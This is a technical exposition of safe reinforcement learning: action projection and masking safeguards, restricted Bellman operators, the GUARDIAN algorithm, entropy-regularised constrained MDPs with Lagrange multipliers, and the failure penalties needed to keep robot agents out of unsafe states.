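Storing the action the policy proposed makes the safeguard part of the environment. If the safeguard replaces a proposed 8 m/s with 4 m/s, the update treats the result of driving at 4 m/s as the result of proposing 8 m/s. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP with altered rewards and transitions. Storing the executed action describes the original environment accurately, but attributes to the policy an action it did not select. Krasowski and colleagues also tried storing the proposed action with a penalty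 subtracted from the reward, and storing both this penalised proposal and the executed action.

The choice of which action to record matters most for on-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learn only from the current policy's actions. They estimate the gradient by averaging the advantage times ∇log π(a|s) over actions drawn from the policy. If substitutes are recorded instead, the average is over the wrong distribution, and unsafe proposals are missing from the data, so the update doesn't discourage them. In a simulated quadrotor task, a PPO agent with continuous actions and random replacement needed the safeguard in 23% of steps when its proposed actions were recorded and 86% when the executed actions were recorded. For TD3, an off-policy algorithm that can learn from another policy's actions, recording the executed actions instead of the proposals lowered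 the rate from 12% to 7%.

### How projection can remove the gradient

Now let the robot choose any speed from 0 to 10 m/s, with 4 still the limit, and let the reward for driving at speed v be −(v − 3)². A policy network proposes 7. Projection reduces this to 4, and the reward is −1. A proposal of 6.9 or 7.1 would also become 4. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the reward to the proposal is

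(−2) × 0 = 0

where −2 is the slope of the reward at 4 m/s and 0 is the change in executed speed per unit change in the proposal. Slowing to 3 would improve the reward, but the network receives no signal to propose less. If the best speed were 9, the zero gradient would do no harm, because the robot would already be driving at the best safe speed.

An agent with several action variables loses only part of its gradient. If the robot also chose a steering angle and projection changed only the speed, it could still learn to steer. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) prove in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that for a common family of safe sets, the gradient disappears in at least one direction whenever projection changes the action, so an agent with a single action variable loses its entire gradient.

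Random proposals help if some of them land in the safe range. With a normal distribution centred on 7, about 0.13% of proposals are below 4 when the standard deviation is 1, and 6.7% when it is 2. The agent can learn from these proposals that slower is better, though it will wait a long time for one when the standard deviation is 1.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compared putting the projection in the policy with putting it in the environment. If it is part of the policy, the algorithm differentiates through it and gets the exact zero described earlier. If it is part of the environment, a second network, the critic, learns the value of each proposed action, and the policy follows the critic's slope. The true value is flat above 4 m/s, but a smooth network fitted to data from both sides of the limit may slope slightly near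 it. In their experiments, the loss of information did more damage when the projection was part of the policy. They also proved that the optimal values coincide under mild assumptions, so the placement affects how well the agent learns but not the best return available to it.

The usual remedy is to penalise the size of the correction. Adding c·(7 − 4)² to the loss gives a gradient of 6c, which moves the proposal down towards 4. Below 4, maximising the reward moves it to 3. The penalty's gradient shrinks near the limit, so a deterministic policy taking small steps would approach 4 without crossing it, but a little randomness gets it across. Across a range of tasks, projection inside the policy with remedies of this kind matched or outperformed projection in the environment with its own penalty.

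A penalty on corrections changes the learned behaviour less than a penalty on harm, because an agent can avoid it by proposing the safe action that the correction would have produced. A policy that always adds noise cannot reliably do this. If the best safe speed is 4 and anything faster is unsafe, a normal distribution centred at 4 proposes an unsafe speed half the time, and the penalty pushes its centre lower.

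Another remedy is to change the mapping. The ray mask, which Walter and colleagues adapted from earlier work, moves every proposal towards the centre of the safe set. In the example, the centre is 2 and the unsafe range extends to 10, so the mask shrinks the eight units between 2 and 10 to the two units between 2 and 4. A proposal of 7 becomes 3.25, and the gradient is a quarter of its normal size instead of zero. The network can then learn to propose 6, which the mask changes to the optimal 3. However, the mask also moves safe proposals, so a proposal of 3 becomes 2.25.

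### The Bellman operator restricted to safe actions

A Bellman operator takes a table of action values and returns an updated one. Let A(s) be the safe action set in state s. An agent that may use only safe actions gets, at best, the highest value among them in the next state, so the restricted operator T is

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′,a′) ]

If the objective also rewards entropy, the earlier derivation of the softmax policy applies unchanged to the safe actions alone, and the maximum gives way to

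α · log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/α), summed over a′ in A(s′)

For the robot with four speeds, the hard maximum over the safe ones is 8, and with α = 1 the log-sum-exp is 8.05.

Both operators are contractions, which means that each application brings any two tables closer together by at least a factor of γ. To prove it, take two tables Q₁ and Q₂ that differ by at most Δ in any entry. Then Q₁ ≤ Q₂ + Δ for every safe action. Adding Δ to every number in a list adds Δ to its maximum, so

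max Q₁ ≤ max Q₂ + Δ

The log-sum-exp also rises when any of its entries rises, and a constant passes straight through it:

α · log Σ exp((Q₂ + Δ)/α) = Δ + α · log Σ exp(Q₂/α)

The next-state value therefore obeys the same inequality. Swapping Q₁ and Q₂ gives the reverse bound, so in either case the two next-state values differ by at most Δ. The reward terms cancel, averaging over next states cannot increase the difference, and the discount factor γ multiplies what remains, so the updated tables differ by at most γΔ.

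By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated updates then converge to a single table from any starting point. With γ = 0.99, the error is below 1% of its initial size after 459 updates. The proof requires bounded rewards, γ below 1 and at least one safe action in every next state. A car that can no longer stop has no safe action, so the operator makes sense only for safe state-action pairs. The proof also assumes exact updates of a complete table, so it does not cover the fitting errors that a neural network introduces.

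### A free learner and a guardian

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, built RLPD-GX, an algorithm based on the restricted operator that learns from both stored data and new experience. A learner with an entropy bonus in its objective proposes actions without any constraint. A guardian projects each proposal onto the safe set, and the algorithm stores the executed action. The value update also masks unsafe actions, setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the others. During training, one schedule moves from short stretches of play to longer ones, and another moves from mostly stored data to an equal mix of stored and new data.

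Atari-100k is a benchmark of 26 video games that gives the agent only 100,000 steps of new experience per game. RLPD-GX had a mean score of 3.02 and a median of 1.25 on this benchmark, where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. The paper's headline gain of 45% is over the earlier hybrid method RLPD, which had a mean of 2.07. EfficientZero V2, which learns only from new experience, was much closer, with a mean of 2.69 and a median of 1.23. RLPD-GX's advantage over EfficientZero V2 comes more from a few high-scoring games than from typical ones.

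The safety measure was the number of steps an agent played Seaquest before its first violation. The median was 9,634 steps for RLPD-GX and 4,156 for the best alternative, a classifier that blocks actions it considers unsafe. An agent limited to viable actions would never commit a violation, so if these are true violations, the guardian's safe set did not account for everything that counted as one. RLPD-GX also had the highest score of six methods on each of five games. On Seaquest it scored 3,062, against 2,760 for the classifier and 2,450 for a Lagrangian method. Its Seaquest score in the main benchmark was 7,245, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

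The best evidence for restricting the value update comes from an agent with the same learner and projection as RLPD-GX but an unrestricted update. Its performance collapsed midway through training and its value errors grew without settling. The safeguard still worked, since the time to first violation stayed about as long as with RLPD-GX. In a separate test on six games, removing only the restricted update cut the score on Qbert from 17,464 to 13,478, slightly below the 13,867 of an agent with no guardian at all. The ranking was the same on Breakout. On the other four games, removing the whole guardian lowered the score more. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, so these small differences may be noise.

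### Where the algorithm departs from its proof

Cai and colleagues prove that the hard-maximum operator is a contraction, but RLPD-GX uses a soft update, which averages over the learner's current policy and includes an entropy term. For a fixed policy, the soft update is also a contraction. The entropy term is the same for any two value tables, so it cancels when their updates are subtracted, and an average of differences is never larger than the largest of them. But the learner's policy changes throughout training, so this shows only that the values would converge if the policy stopped changing.

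RLPD-GX also executes one policy and evaluates another. It projects unsafe actions during execution but rescales the probabilities of the safe actions in the update. For the corridor robot, the projected policy drives at 4 m/s with probability 0.9 and has an average value of 7.7, whereas the rescaled probabilities give 7.0. Off-policy learning allows the two policies to differ, but the problem is that the agent never runs the one it evaluates. Masking at execution or projecting the sampled actions inside the update would remove the mismatch. Masking seems more natural for Atari, where actions are joystick and button commands with no obvious "nearest" safe action. Krasowski and colleagues had already warned that a discrete action space may lack a usable distance.

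The printed update appears to contain a sign error. The objective adds α times the entropy to the reward, and the paper's definition of the soft value also adds it, but the formula for the target subtracts it. With α = 1, the robot's rescaled policy has an entropy of 0.64, so the next-state value should be 7.64, but the printed formula gives 6.36. If every later state were similar and γ were 0.99, the gap in an action value would grow to about 126. The contraction proof holds with either sign because the entropy term cancels, so the values would still converge, but to those of an objective that penalizes randomness in later states. The error may be a misprint that never reached the code.

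The policy update can also make unsafe actions more likely, because it samples from the unrestricted policy and raises the probability of any action the critic rates highly. If the critic wrongly gives driving at 8 m/s a value of 12, the policy moves towards 8 m/s, but the guardian drives at 4 m/s. New experience records only the executed speed, so it can't correct the critic's estimate for 8 m/s. RLPD-GX reduces this risk by taking the lowest estimate from several critics, and previously stored data may also cover some unsafe actions. Applying the mask to the policy update would remove the risk.

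### The 2023 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues made the first experimental comparison of masking, replacement and projection. They used two tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each: TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC), deep Q-networks (DQN), and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions. The table gives the share of steps in which the safeguard changed the action of a quadrotor agent that had been trained with or without a penalty for proposing unsafe actions.

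| Algorithm | Projection | Projection with penalty | Random replacement | Random replacement with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 47% | 44% | 23% | 10% |
| PPO, discrete | 46% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| TD3 | 26% | 26% | 12% | 13% |
| SAC | 52% | 49% | 5% | 5% |
| DQN | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Projection led to more interventions than random replacement with every algorithm, which is consistent with the gradients for the corridor robot. Replacement earned the highest reward on average. Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless a designer already has a suitable controller for it. Small numerical errors sometimes made the projection problem unsolvable, and repeated projection to the edge of the safe set tended to leave few safe actions at the next step.

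In the experiments, the penalty gave the best average reward and the fewest interventions, but its effect varied widely. With discrete actions, it almost eliminated interventions under projection, but for TD3 and SAC it changed very little. A penalty may also need careful tuning in other tasks and could fail altogether if the agent finds a way to exploit it.

In the quadrotor task, safety and reward mostly go together, which favours safeguards of any kind. TD3's average reward was −0.90 without a safeguard and −0.19 with random replacement. In continuous action spaces, the benchmark's version of masking could handle only box-shaped safe sets with the same centre as the full action space, so its mixed results on the quadrotor are weak evidence of what better forms of masking could achieve.

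### Later safeguards

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained and deployed with the same safety filter reaches the same asymptotic performance as one whose training accounts for the constraints. The filter therefore does not limit what the agent can eventually learn, which is a common worry about safeguards. Intuitively, an unsafe proposal earns only the reward of some safe action, and the agent can propose any permitted action directly. The result does not rule out slow learning or a policy that gets stuck before reaching that performance.

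*FAITH* (2026) applies the same separation to high-dimensional systems. A PPO agent learns the task through a filter, and its reward has no safety term, so its objective does not trade task performance against safety. The filter learns from stored experience, including earlier unsafe transitions, so this approach suits training in simulation better than training on hardware that must never fail.

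A safety filter that switches on abruptly can also block the gradient. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) replaces the switch with a gradual transition. As the safety margin shrinks, the policy shifts further towards safe behaviour and explores less. This preserves the gradient, and the agent starts to act cautiously before it needs an intervention.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) avoids corrections by changing the set of actions the agent chooses from. For each limit k(s) ≤ 0, the method adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0, which measures the remaining margin, and requires k(s) + μ = 0. The agent chooses only among directions of movement that preserve this equality, so any action it samples is safe and any standard algorithm can learn from it. The method requires known robot dynamics and smooth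 constraints, and bounded disturbances can still cause bounded violations. Liu and colleagues used it to fine-tune a policy on a real robot playing air hockey.

Walter and colleagues tested safeguards with analytic gradients. Most algorithms estimate from samples how an action affects the reward. A differentiable simulator lets the algorithm calculate this effect directly, by applying the chain rule through the physics and the safeguard. A safeguard that blocks the gradient therefore harms learning immediately. The table gives average returns on three tasks for SHAC, which uses analytic gradients. The numbers in brackets show how many of the ten runs got stuck, and the averages exclude those runs.

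| Safeguard during training | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Household energy system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 (1) | −157 (0) | −114,164 (1) |
| Projection | −8 (2) | −333 (0) | −89,167 (0) |
| Ray mask | −8 (0) | −251 (0) | −8,793 (0) |

The pendulum has a single action variable, so projection can remove its entire gradient, and Walter and colleagues attribute the additional stuck run to this. Penalising the size of the correction made projection perform as well as unsafeguarded training, though one pendulum run still got stuck. Together with the results of Markgraf and colleagues, this suggests that the 2023 advice against projection was too general and that a penalty on corrections often fixes the problem. However, projection made training on the pendulum four to five times slower, and the ray mask made it seven to ten times slower.

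On the pendulum, the return of soft actor-critic, the maximum-entropy algorithm in the comparison, fell from −14 without a safeguard to −424 with the ray mask and −1,083 with projection, while PPO improved under both. Walter and colleagues attribute the drop to soft actor-critic's reliance on the probability of the chosen action. The entropy bonus depends on the probability of the action the agent proposed, but the simulator runs a different action. However, Krasowski and colleagues' soft actor-critic agents learned their pendulum task with projection and ended up needing no interventions.

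## What does an entropy bonus change in the constrained problem?

At the right penalty per unit of cost, the two routes have the same penalized return, so the penalty alone cannot keep the agent within its cost limit. An entropy bonus makes the best policy unique at every penalty, so an algorithm that finds the right penalty also finds the right policy. The bonus also reduces the agent's return somewhat, because it rewards the agent for taking routes that have no other advantage.

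### The soft Lagrangian

Adding the bonus to the Lagrangian gives

L(π,λ) = J_r(π) + α·J_H(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d)

where J_H is the expected discounted entropy of the policy and α is the temperature. For a fixed multiplier λ, this is a maximum-entropy problem with reward r − λc, so the earlier softmax formula applies, with priced action values:

π(a|s) = exp((Q_r(s,a) − λ·Q_c(s,a)) / α) / Z(s)

Here Q_r is the expected discounted reward, including later entropy bonuses, after taking action a in state s, and Q_c is the expected discounted cost. Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Both action values are calculated for an agent that follows this same policy afterwards, so the policy appears on both sides of the equation. Repeated soft Bellman updates solve the equation. In a one-step problem, the formula gives the policy directly because there are no later steps.

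In the two-route example, the odds of the short route against the long one are

p / (1 − p) = exp((4 − λ) / α)

The budget requires p = 0.2, which means odds of 1 to 4. Taking logarithms gives

λ = 4 + α · log 4 ≈ 4 + 1.386α

At temperature 1, the multiplier is 5.39. The short route's extra reward of 4 raises its odds by a factor of about 55, and the multiplier lowers them by a factor of about 218, which gives the required odds of 1 to 4. Of the 5.39, the original 4 cancels the difference in reward, and the additional 1.39 offsets the entropy bonus, which favours an even split.

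The Lagrange multiplier needed to meet the budget depends on the temperature. If a designer adds an entropy bonus at temperature 1 but leaves the multiplier at 4, the agent takes the short route half the time, which is 2.5 times as often as the budget allows. With the multiplier at 5.39, the probability of taking the short route is 0.2 at temperature 1, 0.33 at temperature 2, and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. An algorithm that adjusts the temperature during training, for example to hold entropy at a target, therefore has to keep adjusting the multiplier as well.

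### A dual function without a corner

The table compares the dual function D(λ), the maximum value of the Lagrangian for each multiplier λ, with and without an entropy bonus at temperature 1.

| Price λ | Probability of short route | Cost minus budget | D(λ) with entropy | D(λ) without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | +0.78 | 10.02 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.88 | +0.68 | 8.53 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 7.49 | 6.8 |
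| 5.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 7.30 | 7.08 |
| 6 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 7.33 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 7.62 | 7.6 |

For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ with slope d − J_c, the budget minus the policy's cost. At each λ, D is the maximum over these lines. Without the entropy bonus, the line for "always short" has slope −0.8 and the line for "always long" has slope 0.2. They cross at λ = 4, where D has a corner and its slope jumps from −0.8 to 0.2.

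With entropy, each value of λ has exactly one best policy. Danskin's theorem then implies that D is differentiable and that its slope at λ is the slope of that policy's line. In the example, this slope is 0.2 − p, which rises smoothly with λ and reaches zero where the cost equals the budget. The usual update, which raises λ when the cost is above the budget, is therefore gradient descent on D. Without entropy, starting at λ = 3.95 with a step size of 0.5 produced an endless cycle. With entropy, the same settings raise λ to 4.11 on the first update and then steadily to 5.39.

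The minimum of D is 7.30, the reward of 6.8 plus 0.50 of entropy, so the duality gap is zero here too. Lu and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for every CMDP that meets Slater's condition, using the fact that the entropy term is concave in the occupancy measure.

With an entropy bonus, an almost correct Lagrange multiplier gives an almost correct policy. Without the bonus, a multiplier of 3.95 gives a dual value D of 6.84, only 0.04 above its minimum, but the best policy always takes the short route and uses five times the budget. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2022) proves that, with the bonus, a multiplier whose dual value is within Δ of the minimum gives a policy whose return and constraint errors are at most of order √Δ. Lu and colleagues bound the constraint error by order √(Δ/α), so the guarantee weakens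 as the temperature α falls.

At temperature 0.01, the correct Lagrange multiplier is 4.014, and a multiplier of 3.95 makes the agent take the short route 99% of the time. The dual function D has no corner, but its slope changes so quickly near the minimum that it behaves almost as if it had one. With a step size of 0.5, the multiplier does not converge at any temperature below 0.04. A smaller step size restores convergence but requires more updates.

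### How fast the slope can change

The largest rate at which the slope of D changes with the price determines how large a step is safe. In the two-route example this rate is 1/(4α). For a CMDP with m constraints and costs between 0 and 1, Lu and colleagues prove that it is at most

m / (α(1 − γ)³)

With one constraint, a small change in the Lagrange multiplier changes the soft action values by at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much. Through the softmax, the action probabilities then change by at most 1/α times the change in the soft action values. The resulting change in expected cost is at most 1/(1 − γ)² times the change in the action probabilities.

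Ying and colleagues had proved a similar bound by a different method, measuring how sharply the Lagrangian falls as a policy moves away from the best one. Changing the policy in a rarely visited state hardly affects the Lagrangian, so their bound also divides by the lowest discounted visit frequency of any state under any policy. They have to assume that this frequency is above zero. This coverage assumption holds if every state has some chance of being the starting state. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed frequency is one in 100,000, which can make the bound 100,000 times larger. The assumption fails for a robot that always starts from its charging dock, since some policies never leave the dock.

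None of the three steps in the newer proof involves how often the agent visits a state. This makes sense, because an error in a state the agent rarely reaches has little effect on its expected cost.

### What the bonus costs

With two routes, the entropy bonus doesn't lower the reward once the Lagrange multiplier is set correctly, because the budget alone determines the policy. This changes if there is a third route with reward 2 and cost 0. The long route has a higher reward and is equally safe, so the best policy never takes the third route and still earns 6.8. An agent with an entropy bonus sometimes takes it. The budget keeps the probability of the short route at 0.2, and the softmax divides the remaining 0.8 between the two safe routes, with odds of e^(4/α) to 1 in favor of the long route. The third route therefore has probability 0.8 / (1 + e^(4/α)), and the expected reward falls by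 4 times that probability.

| Temperature | Short route | Long route | Third route | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.786 | 0.014 | 6.74 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.705 | 0.095 | 6.42 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.585 | 0.215 | 5.94 |

The loss is about 0.06 at temperature 1 and 0.86 at temperature 4. At temperature 4 the agent earns less than it would by always taking the long route, even though it uses its whole budget.

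Ying and colleagues give a general limit on this loss, which researchers call regularisation bias. The best policy for the original problem also satisfies the constraint in the regularised problem, and its entropy bonus cannot be negative. The regularised optimum therefore scores at least as high on reward plus bonus. At most α·log n/(1 − γ) of that score is bonus, where n is the number of actions, so the loss of return is at most

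α · log n / (1 − γ)

For the three routes, the limit on the loss is 1.10 at temperature 1 and 4.39 at temperature 4, well above the actual losses. In longer problems, guaranteeing a small loss can require a very low temperature. With four actions and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires a temperature of about 0.007.

The true loss often falls much faster than this as the temperature drops. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that in unconstrained discounted MDPs the error shrinks exponentially in 1/α, at a speed that depends on the problem. The theorem does not cover constraints, but the three-route example behaves the same way, with a loss of only 0.001 at temperature 0.5. The speed in the example depends on the gap of 4 between the two safe routes. Across all possible gaps, the worst-case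 loss is about 0.22α, which is again proportional to the temperature. A designer who does not know the gaps in advance has to plan for this slower rate.

### Choosing the temperature

A low temperature α limits the loss of return but makes the right Lagrange multipliers harder to find. Theoretical analyses therefore choose α to meet a target error ε. The final policy's return should be within order ε of the best feasible return, and the policy should exceed each budget by at most order ε. Because the bias is proportional to α, these analyses usually set α proportional to ε.

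The two bounds above determine how many multiplier updates are needed. With α = ε, keeping √(Δ/α) below ε requires a dual error Δ of at most ε³. The dual function's slope can change at a rate of about 1/ε, and ordinary gradient descent needs a number of updates proportional to this rate divided by Δ, or about 1/ε⁴. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which adds momentum to each step, needs only the square root of this number, or about 1/ε².

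In the accelerated algorithm of Ying and colleagues, an outer loop updates the Lagrange multiplier, and an inner loop uses the natural policy gradient to find the best policy for the current multiplier. On an entropy-regularised MDP, the error of the natural policy gradient shrinks by a constant factor per step, so the inner loop adds only a logarithmic factor to the computation. For the regularised problem with a fixed temperature, the errors in return and constraint are proportional to 1/T after about T steps. For the original problem, without the entropy bonus, the algorithm needs about 1/ε² steps in total to reach error ε.

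With a single constraint, they do better by using bisection. The expected cost falls steadily as the Lagrange multiplier rises, so testing the midpoint of an interval shows which half contains the right multiplier. They use a policy that stays strictly within the budget to set an upper bound on the multiplier. In the two-route example at temperature 1, the bound is 6.5, and ten halvings of the interval from 0 to 6.5 bring the expected cost to within about 0.001 of the budget. The total work grows only as the square of log(1/ε).

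Their proofs assume coverage, Slater's condition, a zero duality gap, exact gradients, and a table with an entry for every state and action.

*Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues, 2022) extends this fast rate to a few constraints. The method keeps a region known to contain the optimal Lagrange multipliers, one per constraint, and repeatedly cuts away part of it using the constraint values measured at a central point. The number of cuts grows roughly in proportion to the number of constraints and to log(1/ε). The method sets the temperature α to the cube root of the dual error Δ, which makes α and √(Δ/α) equal. Because the dual error shrinks exponentially with the number of cuts, taking its cube root only triples the number needed.

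The theory's constants are large because they involve dividing by a parameter of about 10⁻⁷, although the paper notes that much larger values, around 0.1, work in practice. The proof assumes uniform ergodicity instead of coverage. This means that the starting state's influence on where the agent is likely to be fades at a steady exponential rate. The assumption fails if, for example, a robot can never leave whichever of two rooms it starts in.

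Gladin and colleagues also tested the method on Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing its tip up to a given height, with two added constraints. They used neural network policies, which the proof does not cover. The method reached a higher total reward than AR-CPO, an accelerated method with the same kind of entropy bonus, and took about as long to train.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Ying et al. and Gladin et al. both end training by solving the regularised problem once more at the final Lagrange multiplier. This gives a single policy, so the agent doesn't have to sample from a stored mixture of policies. But both methods need an inner loop for every multiplier update, which most implementations shorten to a few policy steps.

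Lu and colleagues (October 2026) prove guarantees for both arrangements without a coverage assumption. They add a second regulariser, (μ/2)·λ², to the dual function, which gives D a minimum curvature, so earlier errors shrink geometrically instead of accumulating. With an accurate inner loop, plain gradient descent then needs about 1/ε² steps, the same as the accelerated method.

The best policy changes whenever the Lagrange multiplier does, so a policy that takes only one step per multiplier update lags behind it. If the multiplier changes slowly enough, the policy stays close to the best one, and the total is about 1/ε⁵ steps. The total falls to 1/ε^3.5 if the algorithm first solves the problem accurately at the initial multiplier. Near the best policy, each policy step roughly squares the remaining error, so taking two steps per update lowers the exponent to 2.75, and taking three lowers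 it to 2.375.

The table compares how the work grows as the target error ε shrinks. It omits constant factors, and it also omits logarithmic factors where the work grows as a power of 1/ε.

| Method | Work | If ε is halved | Assumption about states | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, accelerated | 1/ε² | 4 times | Coverage | Tabular |
| Ying and colleagues, one constraint | log²(1/ε) | Slightly more | Coverage | Tabular |
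| Gladin and colleagues | log²(1/ε) | Slightly more | Uniform ergodicity | Tabular |
| Lu and colleagues, accurate inner loop | 1/ε² | 4 times | None | Tabular |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times | None | Tabular, log-linear |

A log-linear policy is a softmax over scores that are linear in a fixed list of features, so the number of parameters does not grow with the number of states. The 1/ε^3.5 rate holds for such policies only if the features can represent the soft action values to within order ε⁴. For a target error ε of 0.1, the representation error must be about 0.0001 or less, which hand-chosen features will rarely achieve.

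The experiments do not test the main theoretical advance. Apart from the two-armed bandit, they use two grid worlds with 21 and 25 states, and episodes start in every state with equal probability, so coverage holds. The step sizes also do not follow the theory. In one grid world, with γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.0001, the theorem allows steps of about 0.0000002 for the Lagrange multiplier, but the smallest step that Lu and colleagues tried was 500 times larger. Their method still converged without oscillating, and faster than the five alternatives. The worst-case constants therefore seem very pessimistic, at least for problems this small.

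### Regularising the price

The second regulariser has a cost of its own. The entropy bonus takes its toll on return, but the term (μ/2)·λ² pulls the price towards zero and so weakens the constraint. At the minimum of the regularised dual function,

J_c = d + μλ

whenever the price is above zero. With α = μ = 0.01, the two-route agent settles at a price of 4.01 and takes the short route with probability 0.24, which puts its cost 20% above the budget. The designer can compensate by asking for a budget of 0.16, but has to estimate the price beforehand to know how much to subtract.

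*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to allow a higher temperature than an earlier analysis did. The earlier analysis let the cap on the price grow as ε shrank, which required a temperature of order ε². Tran and colleagues fix the cap at a level that the regularised price never reaches. The violation is then exactly the regularisation weight times the price, so a temperature of order ε is enough.

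Their agent also has to learn how the environment behaves, whereas the main results above assume that each policy's values and costs are known. It uses optimistic estimates, which encourage it to try actions it has seldom tried by overrating them. If the policy class can represent every update exactly, the final policy has an error of order ε after about 1/ε⁶ episodes, compared with 1/ε¹⁴ under the earlier analysis. In general, any algorithm needs at least about 1/ε² episodes. If the policy class cannot represent the updates exactly, the final error includes an extra term proportional to the cube root of the approximation error, so an approximation error of 0.001 adds a constant multiple of 0.1.

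Optimism suits a safety constraint poorly because the agent overestimates how safe an untried action is, as well as how rewarding. The guarantee also covers only the final policy, so the agent may violate the constraint while it explores. The experiment supports the theory's basic prediction on a small synthetic problem, where the regularised agent's return and constraint error settled down over 15,000 policy updates, while those of an unregularised agent kept swinging more widely.

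### Breaking the tie without entropy

Entropy is not the only way to make the best policy unique. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, an earlier paper from the same group, use a quadratic penalty on the constraint violation together with a price. In the two-route example at a price of 4, the objective near p = 0.2 becomes

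6.8 − (β/2)·(p − 0.2)²

where β is the weight of the penalty. The maximum is exactly p = 0.2 for any positive β. A squared penalty alone leaves the policy slightly over budget, but here the price does the work of holding the cost down, and the penalty only has to break the tie. Because nothing in the objective rewards randomness, the agent also has no reason to take the third route.

The policy update becomes the difficult step because the penalty depends on the policy's average cost, so the reward that the agent should maximise changes every time the policy does. The proven rate is 1/ε⁶ for tabular and log-linear policies, which is slower than for the entropy-based methods, and the proof requires coverage. For log-linear policies, the features must also be accurate to order ε¹⁶. However, with neural networks, the method performed about as well as CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO on simulated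 robots from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark.

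## How large must a failure penalty be when randomness is rewarded?

The simplest way to keep an agent out of certain states is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward whenever it enters one. The designer doesn't need to know which states are viable. A fixed penalty can't hold the two-route agent to a budget of 0.2, but it can enforce a ban. If taking the short route counts as a failure, any penalty F above 4 makes the agent always take the long route. But with an entropy bonus, the agent will occasionally take the short route no matter how large the penalty is.

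### Exact penalties without entropy

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty is enough in any deterministic environment where unviable states lead to failure within a bounded number of steps. Above some threshold, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe from every viable state and is also optimal for the constrained problem. Raising the penalty lowers the value of every unviable state but does not change the value of safe behaviour, because a safe policy never incurs it. A large enough penalty therefore makes leaving the viability kernel worse than anything that can happen inside it.

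Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simple version of the calculation. Suppose that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that failure comes at most T steps after the fatal action and ends the episode. At best, the agent earns r_max for T steps and then pays the penalty. A safe agent earns at least r_min forever. The penalty is therefore large enough if

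r_max·(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) − γᵀ·F < r_min/(1 − γ)

which rearranges to

F > [(r_max − r_min)/γᵀ − r_max] / (1 − γ)

For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives the following sufficient penalties.

| Steps to failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 72 | 22 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 173 |

The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward function. *Safe Value Functions* computes it for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. If the satellite is rewarded only for settling at the target altitude, any positive failure penalty works. Rewarding it for being near that altitude at any speed raises the threshold to 111, because a satellite that is already moving too fast to be saved can still collect the reward. Penalizing high speed and thrust instead raises the threshold to 136, because some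 viable states are then worth less than a quick failure.

### Why entropy breaks the guarantee

With an entropy bonus at temperature α, the penalty F enters the softmax just as the multiplier did, so the odds of the short route are exp((4 − F) / α). An exponential is never zero, so the probability p of taking the short route is positive for every finite F. The designer has to accept some probability of failure and choose the penalty to match. For a probability of at most 0.001, the penalty must be at least

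F = 4 + α · log 999 ≈ 4 + 6.9α

| Temperature | Penalty needed for p = 0.001 | p with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.000006 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 17.8 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 31.6 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 73.1 | 0.35 |

With a penalty of 10, the agent almost never takes the short route at temperature 1, but takes it almost one time in five at temperature 4. The limit of 0.001 applies to each choice separately, so the risk over a whole episode can be much higher.

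### What a finite penalty can still guarantee

In 2025, Massiani and colleagues extended the analysis to maximum-entropy objectives. They prove (Theorem 2) that for a fixed temperature and any positive tolerances δ and ε, however small, there is a finite penalty threshold. Above it, the optimal policy takes each critical action with probability at most δ, and its probabilities for viable actions differ by less than ε from those of the best policy under a true ban. The penalised problem can therefore approximate the constrained one as closely as the designer wants, but never matches it exactly.

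The proof gives a penalty that is large enough for the δ part:

F > [G + α·(E + log(1/δ))] / w

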